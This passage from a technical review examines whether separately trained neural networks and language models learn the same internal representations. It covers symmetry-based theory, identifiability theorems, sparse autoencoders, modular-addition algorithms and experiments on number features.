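*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry. A mathematical *group* is a set of moves that can be combined and undone, such as shifting the calendar by some number of months. The paper proves that if a group of moves leaves M* unchanged, the embeddings are built from a fixed set of basic patterns belonging to that group. For shifts round a circle, these patterns are the sines and cosines above.

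They first repeated the test on the months with a smaller, 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. Averaging over all pairs of months the same interval apart reproduced 87% of the variation in the table, so the symmetry is good but not exact. Exact symmetry would also give the two directions of each loop equal eigenvalues, but the measured values were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first loop and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second.

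Their new example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. *Transposition* moves every note of a chord up by the same amount, and *inversion* turns the chord upside down, which swaps major and minor. Together these moves account for 82% of the variation in how often chords appear near one another. The theory predicts that the major and minor chords form separate, interleaved circles. After a rotation, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.40 when the researchers shuffled the chords' names.

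The largest loop was the circle of fifths, in which C major is next to G major rather than C-sharp major. Major chords have the same twelve-step symmetry as months, but the musical counts make a different loop the largest. We can therefore expect two models to share a shape only if both the symmetry and the counts are similar.

*Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) found that most of the open models it tested, each with around 100 billion parameters, contain a map of the night sky. In the better cases, a linear readout placed a star or constellation with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Storan and colleagues reasoned that if the association between two stars depends only on the angle between them, the representation should consist of *spherical harmonics*, the equivalent of waves on the surface of a sphere. The simplest harmonics give a plain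 sphere, and later ones add finer detail. Storan and colleagues found this sequence in five of the seven models they examined, but it was weak in Mixtral-8x22B and scrambled in GPT-OSS-120B.

For the musical and astronomical results on neural networks, Storan and colleagues predicted the shape of a network's hidden states from a table of associations that they took from those same hidden states. They did this both for the language models and for ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on sequences of chords. The results therefore show that the hidden states have the expected symmetry, but not that the symmetry came from the training data.

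To look for a source in text, they searched 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which stars close together in the sky tended to appear together in the text. Embeddings from these four books (131,000 words) formed a rough sphere. Their average cosine similarity with the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. This is weaker support than the chorales provide, because they had chosen the books for a closely related property. The 17 million words of general Wikipedia text had no such pattern, partly because many star names have other meanings.

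Storan and colleagues estimate that a text with 32 to 64 times as many mentions as the four books would give a sphere as accurate as the one in Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. A model of that size could well have been trained on that much text about stargazing, but nobody has checked its training data, and a map of the sky could also come from tables of coordinates. If the source is specialist books, two models may share the map only if both were trained on enough of them. Models would then share the map of the sky less reliably than the representation of the months, which appear in all kinds of text.

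### Capacity and training objective

The same text can also produce different shapes. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to compress a record of which common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia and then reconstruct the record. When there were 10,000 words to track and the middle layer had 1,000 dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle. This saves room because "December" can help the network reconstruct "Christmas" when both are present.

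As the researchers widened the middle layer, the vectors for the months moved closer to right angles with one another and the circle disappeared. Roman numerals kept their order up to greater widths. Clusters of related words also weakened in wider layers, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

Prieto and colleagues' network differs from word2vec in its objective. Word2vec is trained to reproduce the associations between words, so extra capacity lets it reproduce the circle more accurately. Prieto and colleagues' network only has to output which words were present, and with enough capacity it can give each month its own direction. Whether the third step of the data-constraint argument holds therefore depends on the task and the network's capacity. If the superposition hypothesis is right, language models are short of capacity too. Developers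 also usually train them with weight decay, so we might reasonably expect them to behave more like the compressed network, though this has not been proved.

A familiar shape can also appear without these statistics. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were associated in the data. The network still learned a map, because coordinates are useful for the task. For a similar reason, networks trained on modular addition learn circles. Finding a circle in two models therefore doesn't show that both learned it from the same source.

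### How far this supports the five steps

The first step has the strongest support, because researchers can measure the symmetry in text without training a model. For word embeddings, the next three steps also hold to a good approximation: representing the associations reduces the training error, the best solutions differ only by a rotation, and training finds them from small random starting values. Only the symmetry is special to months. The embeddings of any group of words follow from M*, but without a symmetry, researchers have to compute them numerically instead of deriving their shape by hand.

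For language models, the third and fourth steps rest on observation. The theory predicts a circle and several models have one, but no theorem rules out a language model that predicts text equally well and represents the months in another way. Models that have the circle also share it only in the first three senses. Sharing it does not determine which neurons or latents represent the months, so it does not support the fifth step. It also does not determine how a model uses the circle, as Llama's calendar arithmetic showed.

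Even the meaning of the circle is in some doubt. The theory fixes the positions of twelve words but doesn't determine whether the points between them represent anything. Engels and colleagues reported that the circles they found reflect a continuous notion of time, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions the ring interpretation for the days of the week.

Most concepts lack the symmetry that months have. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words will lack it, and they chose months, chords and stars because these have it. Karkada and colleagues add that the shapes researchers have found for hierarchies, such as kinds of animal, remain unexplained. Concepts such as deception are even harder to explain. We could compute an embedding for the word "deception" from M*, but a language model's feature for deceptive behaviour need not be tied to that word or any other.

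## Theory: what must match when two models give the same outputs

For word embeddings, researchers can work out from the text which representation training will find. Language models are too complicated for that, so theorists have also started from the outputs, asking how much two models' hidden states can differ if their outputs are the same. A representation is called *identifiable* if the model's outputs determine it, perhaps up to some harmless change. Identifiability would support the third step of the data-constraint argument, because only one representation, apart from such changes, could give a particular set of predictions.

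### A change that the outputs cannot reveal

The last step of a language model is simple. The model has summarised the text so far, x, in a final hidden state f(x), which is a list of M numbers. It also stores a vector g(y) of the same length for every token y (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is that token's score, or *logit*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

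p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summing over all tokens y′.

The probabilities depend on f and g only through their dot products, so, as with word2vec's two lists, a change to one can cancel a change to the other. Suppose we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix A, and every token vector by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ. Then

(Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f·g,

and no output changes. For example, let f = (1, 2), g = (3, 1) and A = [[2, 1], [0, 1]]. The original product is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. The new vectors are (4, 2) and (1.5, −0.5), and their product is 4×1.5 − 2×0.5 = 5.

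The two models give the same outputs, but a researcher who examined their neurons and hidden states would find differences. The first neuron in the new model outputs 2f₁ + f₂, a mixture of both neurons in the old one. A also changes the angles and distances between hidden states. For example, the hidden states (1, 2) and (2, −1) have equal lengths and meet at a right angle, but A turns them into (4, 2) and (3, −1), which have different lengths and are 45 degrees apart.

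Linear probes still work after this change if we retrain them. A probe with weights w takes the dot product w·f, and a probe with weights A⁻ᵀw gives the same reading in the new model. A steering vector v must become Av, because it is added to the hidden state. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) warns against confusing the two. If (3, 1) is a probe, its counterpart in the new model is (1.5, −0.5), but if (3, 1) is a steering vector, its counterpart is (7, 1). The paper adds that the usual penalty on large probe weights makes the result of retraining depend on the coordinates, unless A is a rotation or reflection.

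### Equal outputs force a linear match

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that a linear map is the only difference that can hide in this way. Their proof is short. For any two tokens a and b, the denominator of the softmax cancels, which leaves

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

If two models give the same probabilities, they agree on the left-hand side for every pair of tokens. Take M pairs, and put the M difference vectors into the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

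f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ f′(x).

The same matrix L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ works for every input, so the two models match in Sense 3, after a linear map.

The *diversity condition* requires L and L′ to be invertible, which takes at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models meet this requirement easily. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. An image classifier with ten categories and 512 dimensions has too few outputs. They constrain at most nine dimensions, and the other 503 could contain anything.

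The theorem assumes nothing about architecture or training, so it would apply to both transformers and recurrent networks. However, both models must have the same vocabulary and M, and the theorem covers only the final hidden state. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, representations were much more linearly related across models at the final layer than at three earlier layers. In a smaller experiment on images, the match improved as they added data and widened the networks.

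### Nearly equal outputs guarantee much less

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average over inputs of

Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)].

Training a language model amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the text and the model's predictions, so two good models might make predictions that are close in KL. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this closeness doesn't guarantee similar hidden states.

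In a two-dimensional version of their construction, the vectors for the possible labels sit around a circle, and each input's hidden state points towards the correct label. A second model has the labels in a different order around the circle. If the label vectors are long, both models give nearly all the probability to the correct label. They differ only in how they divide the remainder, which hardly affects the KL divergence. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none, never rose above 0.001.

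Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional hidden states. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. However, their KL divergence from each other was about 1.1, so they performed almost equally well without giving nearly equal outputs. Two dimensions is also unusually few for ten categories. On a toy task, wider networks had more similar outputs and hidden states.

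A stricter kind of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the full lists of logits, u(x) and u′(x), after shifting each list to average zero. The squared logit distance d² is the average of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖², so a disagreement about an absurd next word counts as much as one about a likely word. They prove that

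mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. If some direction in the hidden state barely affects the logits, μ is small and the guarantee is weak. They also prove that when a linear probe can read a concept from one model, some linear probe can approximately read it from the other, with an error bound proportional to d².

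A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if no token's probability ever falls below some floor τ. Even then the bound is

d² ≤ [4(log τ)² / τ] × KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues therefore consider the bound too weak to help in practice.

They tested the difference by *distillation*, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher learned to recognise 33 kinds of bird and an attribute such as crest colour. Students that minimised KL divergence named the birds at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes on these students did only slightly better than guessing at the attribute. Probes on students trained to match the teacher's logits did far better, and in one version came within 17 percentage points of probes on the teacher. A distilled model can therefore copy another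 model's answers but lack a feature that researchers found in that model.

When two language models are trained separately on text, neither is trained on the other's logits. Ordinary training might still bring their logits close together, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers mostly study layers in the middle of a network, where later layers can undo a change before it reaches the output. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) argues that any invertible linear map can be applied to a hidden layer's coordinates without changing the outputs. Attention, which moves information between words in a transformer, allows the same kind of freedom. It scores pairs of words by the dot product of a "query" and a "key", so, as Yao and colleagues point out, we can transform the queries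 by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the model's behavior. Some other parts of a network, such as the switching threshold behind Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, allow less freedom.

Picozzi tested whether ten language models agreed on which pairs of texts were close together. The average rank correlation was 0.88 when closeness was measured by the models' next-word probabilities. For distances between hidden states, it was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last layer. The 0.61 is compatible with Roeder and colleagues' theorem, because a linear map need not preserve distances. But the models' outputs also differed, and some of their hidden states may have differed by more than a linear map.

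With an extra assumption, theorists can get a closer match than this freedom suggests. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, assume that the layers after the one being studied stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. This rules out the trick of stretching a hidden layer and squashing it again later. They prove that if two such models have the same outputs, their hidden states match after a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most a constant times

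√(2L + L²).

The match is exact if L is zero, but the guarantee weakens quickly as L grows. The square root is 0.14 when L is 0.01, and 0.46 when L is 0.1. L is hard to measure in real networks, but Picozzi found that some directions in a language model's hidden states affect its output much more than others, which suggests that L is not small in that model.

Real models may match better than the theory requires. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, trained from different random seeds. Aligning their representations with the best rotation left an average error of 15% of the representation's diameter. The best general linear map left an error of 13%, and matching individual coordinates one to one left 22%.

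Outputs also constrain how a model responds to its input. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) proves that if two models' logits differ by at most δ on an input and on all slightly altered versions of it, each position in the input must have a similar influence on the logits in both models. If each model's response is smooth enough, the bound on the difference in influence shrinks with √δ, so logits that are 100 times closer give a bound only 10 times tighter. The steps between input and output could still differ, as they did in Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting networks.

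### What would fix the individual axes

Even if a rotation lined up two models perfectly, we would not know which directions in the shared space were the features. A well-known result suggests that data alone can't identify them. Suppose the pictures in a dataset vary in size and brightness, which are independent and follow identical bell curves. Then (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A learner that sees only the pictures cannot tell which pair produced them.

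Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond bell curves. Any two or more independent continuous factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new coordinate depend on every old one but leave the overall distribution unchanged. Learners therefore need a built-in preference among representations, and that preference has to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods meant to separate such factors. The seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

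Locatello and colleagues' theorem does not rule out transfer between models. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues distinguish *structural identifiability*, which means recovering the true factors behind the data, from *statistical identifiability*, which means getting the same representation from each training run. The theorem is about the first. Two networks with the same built-in preference could learn the same axes even if those axes don't match the true factors, and a finding about one network would still apply to the other.

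One way to choose axes is *independent component analysis* (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent and don't follow a bell curve. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues applied it to each model separately. For the two Pythia seeds, this closed 25% of the gap between pairing off the original coordinates and using the best rotation. For one pair of image models, it closed 59%.

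Sparsity is the other common assumption, and SAEs rely on it. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which sparsity fixes all the axes. Suppose each data point is a weighted sum of at most k entries from a dictionary of m directions, where m can be larger than the number of dimensions. If k is 1, every point lies on one of m lines through the origin. Any other dictionary that reproduces the points using one entry each must have an entry along each of those lines. It is therefore the same dictionary apart from order and scale, and a dictionary with its axes turned by 45 degrees would no longer fit the data.

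For larger k, the same conclusion holds if two conditions are met:

- No two different combinations of k or fewer entries produce the same data point.
- There are enough suitably varied data points.

An invertible linear map preserves the first condition and doesn't change which entries are active. Together with Roeder and colleagues' theorem, this implies that if two models had identical outputs, and their final hidden states were exact sparse sums of this kind, their dictionary entries would match one for one (Sense 4), even if no rotation lined up the two spaces.

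Real SAEs fall well short of these conditions. One version of Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires k + 1 random samples from every possible set of k active entries. For a dictionary of 4,096 entries with 40 active at a time, that is about 10⁹⁸ samples. Fewer may well be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it. SAEs also reproduce hidden states only approximately, and are trained to minimise squared error. Yao and colleagues note that only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve this error in general, so stretching the hidden states can change which dictionary an SAE learns.

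Newer theorems address SAEs directly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover the true features if they are so sparse that almost every input activates only one, the dictionary is large enough, and the features do not interfere in certain ways. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) allows many active features and some reconstruction error. It shows that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and reconstruct equally well but activate different latents on the same input, so a stable dictionary is not enough. It then proves that two SAEs trained on the same hidden states will nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of their latents, if the reconstruction error is low, the latents active on any two inputs point in sufficiently different directions, and latents occur in varied combinations.

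On artificial data, one of their modified SAEs gave almost identical results from different seeds. On Pythia-160M, the same design reconstructed the hidden states more accurately than any other they tried, but its results matched least between seeds. They suspect that training is the remaining obstacle. If so, the results differ because training fails to reach a solution that, according to the theory, is nearly unique.

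## Controlled experiments: changing the task, the data, the architecture or the seed

Theory can narrow down the representations that would work, but it rarely predicts which one a network will learn. To find out, researchers train networks that differ in only one respect and compare their features. If two networks differ only in seed, any difference in their features must be due to chance. If a difference appears whenever the training text changes and not otherwise, the text caused it. We can't draw such conclusions by comparing commercial models, because they differ in data, size and design all at once. But controlled experiments require training many networks, so most of the networks are small and many of the tasks are artificial.

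### Networks that combine shuffles

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda drew their distinction between strong and weak universality from experiments of this kind. They trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. One group consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and must output the single shuffle, ab, that has the same effect as doing both.

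Mathematicians can write each shuffle as a matrix in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The simplest useful version has one number per shuffle, which is +1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Other versions use matrices of size 4×4, 5×5 or 6×6. Apart from a trivial version that assigns 1 to every shuffle, this group has six basic versions, and all others are combinations of these. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues found has three steps:

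1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹. This sum is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix.

In the network the researchers studied most closely, two basic versions of the algorithm explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Discarding everything else in the scores reduced the network's error on new examples by 70%. The researchers found signs of the same algorithm in transformers and in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain networks of stacked layers) trained on seven groups with four seeds each.

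However, the seed affected which versions a network used and how many. Across 50 seeds on the shuffles of five objects, networks most often used two, typically the +1/−1 version and one of the two 4×4 versions. Others used more than two, or used the 5×5 versions, and none used the 6×6 version. Networks used one of the 4×4 versions less often than the other, even though it would have performed better for the same total size of weights.

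A researcher who understood one of these networks would therefore know what kinds of circuit to look for in another, but not which of them it contained. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that a "periodic table" of features might still exist for real tasks, with each network using some of the entries.

Researchers disagree even about the algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. It relies on *cosets*, which are sets of elements that are equivalent in some respect, such as all the shuffles that move the first object to third place. Chughtai and colleagues had supported their explanation by removing parts of the networks and measuring the damage. An explanation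 can evidently pass such tests without being the only one that fits, which is a problem for any claim that two networks share an algorithm.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition, or clock arithmetic, is a simpler group task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found two different algorithms. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle, much as a clock face has 6 at 180 degrees and 8 at 240 degrees.

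The *Clock* algorithm adds the angles. For 8 + 6, the total is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network does this with the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and the matching one for the sine. It therefore has to multiply numbers that come from one input by numbers that come from the other, which attention can do.

The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies towards 7 o'clock, and the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1 o'clock, so both are on one line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, and each other answer has its own line. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. It can do so by doubling the midpoint's angle, since 30 and 210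 degrees both become 60 degrees. This doesn't require multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ordinary layers can easily compute absolute values.

For a circle on which neighbouring numbers are an angle w apart, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a circle of 12 numbers, for example, the pair 4 and 10 and the pair 5 and 11 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish them even though their sums are 2 and 4. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks therefore use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle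 is closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. In a transformer with attention fixed at a constant value, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained 75%. They then trained many networks with settings between constant and ordinary attention. As attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher attention settings.

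A modest change in design therefore changed the algorithm, with the data held fixed. Many networks used neither of these algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later work.

### Whether the two algorithms are really one

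McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. To find 8 + 6 on a clock, we could first work out that the answer has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also has a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so it must be 2, 6 or 10. These lists are called cosets, and the answer is 2, the only number on both.

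This does not work exactly for 59, which is prime, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate version. As an input number increases, a typical neuron's input rises and falls in a regular wave. If we rearrange the numbers round a circle so that the wave completes just one cycle, the neuron is active on a run of neighbouring numbers. This run is an *approximate coset*. Neurons with different frequencies are active on different runs, and the right answer gets the highest total score because all of these neurons add to it.

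They checked this in MLPs and in Clock and Pizza transformers. After the rearrangement, first-layer neurons from all three looked alike. Their theory also predicts that networks can add reliably modulo n with a number of frequencies proportional to log n, and the number in trained networks grew at about that rate. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

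The account needs a more complicated formula for neurons after the first layer in deeper transformers. McCracken and colleagues also don't know why one-layer MLPs that receive the numbers directly use every available frequency, while those with a second layer or a learned embedding use only a handful. They extend their claim to shuffles using Stander and colleagues' cosets, but have not tested the many groups in between.

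Both teams seem right about the level they describe. Almost any two algorithms look the same if described vaguely enough, but McCracken and colleagues' description still makes a successful prediction about the number of frequencies. It leaves out the details that determine when a network is unreliable. Near-opposite inputs weaken the Pizza algorithm but not the Clock, so a researcher who studied one network could mispredict the other's errors.

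These tasks may also exaggerate how much the seed matters. In addition modulo 59, renumbering the inputs turns any frequency into any other, so the data don't favor any of them. Natural text is less symmetric. For the months, for example, the pattern of word counts makes the once-a-year circle the largest. Symmetry can't explain the differences between networks on the shuffles, though, because a 4×4 version and a 5×5 version are not interchangeable, and networks still differed in which they used.

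### The same picture from two different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, changed how a network reached its solution. Their networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which of 15 images would parent the next generation. A small network drew each picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and researchers can display each neuron's activity as a picture too.

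One network evolved on Picbreeder draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered network, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The two networks draw identical-looking skulls using different internal features. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides of the image match only at the output. Changing single weights in the evolved network could make the skull wink or widen its mouth, but in the copy, such changes produced meaningless distortions.

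Kumar and colleagues propose that conventional training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. "Fractured" means the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and "entangled" means mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with one another. If this were common in language models, a researcher who found a mechanism for addition might have found only one of several, and another model might split addition among its mechanisms differently.

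Kumar and colleagues have little evidence from language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that correct answers don't prove that the model's representations are no longer fractured. That is true, but it makes their hypothesis hard to test from answers alone. Llama does reuse neurons in at least one case, since it relies on the same ones for calendar arithmetic as for ordinary sums.

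The copy is unlikely to look disorganised simply because it contains the same tidy features in rotated coordinates. Kumar and colleagues tried another set of axes and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The copy still looked disorganised, and the evolved network still varied in sensible ways.

It is harder to know how far the result generalises. A network trained to draw one skull gains little from representing symmetry, because its training data contains no other skulls, whereas a language model's training data contains the same regularities in many contexts. Cao and Yamins's principle implies that such an easy task should have many solutions. Producing three colour values per pixel also constrains the hidden layers much less than producing tens of thousands of next-word probabilities. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data or a different architecture might help,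 but they doubt that more data would help with knowledge that appears rarely. They also compared an evolved network with a trained one, while interpretability researchers mostly want to transfer findings between trained networks.

The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew new connections, and people chose which networks survived. Kumar and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same evolutionary method, aimed at a fixed target picture, produced much more bloated networks. Evolution alone is therefore probably not the explanation. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human breeders with AI models that judge images. The resulting skull network was less fractured than Kumar and colleagues' copy, but it lacked separate controls for the mouth and eyes.

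Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that a network's wiring affects how symmetrical its patterns are. When they kept the evolved network's sparse connections and retrained its other weights by gradient descent, some of the symmetry returned. They also repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others from a densely connected network, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not have this effect. The number of layers also affected the results, and the best number differed from picture to picture.

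Changing the training objective can also make the representations learned by gradient descent less fractured. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including two of Kumar's co-authors, trained a second network to reconstruct the main network's hidden activity, and penalised the main network for activity that the second could not reconstruct. The penalty favours regular patterns, and a network trained with it to draw a butterfly developed visibly more orderly internal representations. On division modulo 97, the same penalty cut the number of training steps a transformer needed to solve new problems by a factor of about 12. Gradient descent therefore doesn't inevitably produce fractured representations, and two networks with the same output can differ internally because only one was trained with such a penalty.

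### Numbers in language models

For the controlled experiments in *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. Each whole number from 0 to 999 had its own token, and so its own embedding.

Fu and colleagues put the embeddings in numerical order and used a Fourier transform to split the sequence into waves. A spike at period 10 means some component of the embeddings repeats every ten numbers. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers, recurrent networks (which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory) and older word embeddings. The spikes also appeared in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

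They then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. Their score, κ, is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy:

κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

where T is the number of possible remainders. For remainders modulo 10, which are just last digits, κ was 85 for the transformer, or about 87% correct. It was 78 for Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network. For an LSTM, an older recurrent design, the probe did no better than guessing, even though the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

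#### Why a spike is not enough

A theorem in the paper explains how this can happen. Sort the N numbers into T groups by their remainder and average the embeddings in each group. The total power Φ of the waves that repeat every T numbers satisfies

Φ = N × (variance of the group averages).

If Φ is zero, all the group averages are equal. Fu and colleagues trained their linear probes with logistic regression, which gives the embedding no weight in that case, so their probes need some power at the right period to beat guessing. Their conclusion that no linear probe can beat guessing when Φ is zero is slightly too strong. If three even numbers have the values −2, 1 and 1 and three odd numbers are all at 0, both groups average 0, yet a cut at 0.5 sorts five of the six correctly.

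It isn't sufficient, because the groups can overlap even when their averages differ. Suppose the embedding of n is a single number,

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit).

Suppose each number from 0 to 999 is represented by a single value, which is A times its last digit plus B times the number formed by its remaining digits. Let A be 5. If B is 0.03, 47 becomes 35.12, and every number ending in 7 lies between 35 and 38. The ten last-digit groups are separate, and a linear probe can recover the last digit almost perfectly. If B is 31, the numbers ending in 7 are spread from 35 to 3,104 and mixed in with the others, and the best linear probe is right only about 11% of the time. The Fourier power at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on A.

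The LSTM's embeddings had a similar problem. They varied so much among numbers with the same last digit that the differences between groups were lost. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four didn't help. Adding *residual connections*, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised κ from chance to 39 for last digits and 85 for telling odd from even. A researcher who compared only the spikes would have concluded that the original LSTM and the transformer shared a feature, even though a linear probe could read it only from the transformer.

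#### Removing information from the text

Fu and colleagues kept the transformer fixed and limited what it could learn from, to find out what in the text produces the readable form. In some runs they altered the numbers, and in others they left the text unchanged but restricted which tokens the model could process together.

| Change | κ for last digits |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
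| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for runs of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The spikes survived every change, including the last one, so the overall frequency of each number is enough to produce them, but it is not enough to produce the readable form. When the model saw only one number at a time, it could still learn which words go with which numbers, and κ was 45. When the numbers came from other documents, it could learn only from the order of the numbers, and κ was 29. Neither source alone accounts for the full score, so the model must combine them.

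This is some of the best evidence in language models for the first two steps of the data-constraint argument. Fu and colleagues removed information from the training of actual language models and found that a feature weakened, whereas Karkada and colleagues' similar test on the months used only word embeddings. The feature also seems useful. When Fu and colleagues trained the original model and the one with random numbers on long addition, the original learned faster. But random numbers would also have damaged everything else the model knew about numbers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the last-digit feature.

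#### Optimizers and tokenizers

Models trained with different optimizers (the rules for updating weights) learn much the same feature, but how well they learn it varies. In the transformer, κ for last digits was 85 with Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW. Gated DeltaNet also did better with Muon (78 against 70), while Mamba-2, another recurrent design, did slightly better with AdamW (80 against 77). The spikes hardly changed. A probe's accuracy in one model is therefore only a rough guide to its accuracy in another, even when both were trained on the same text.

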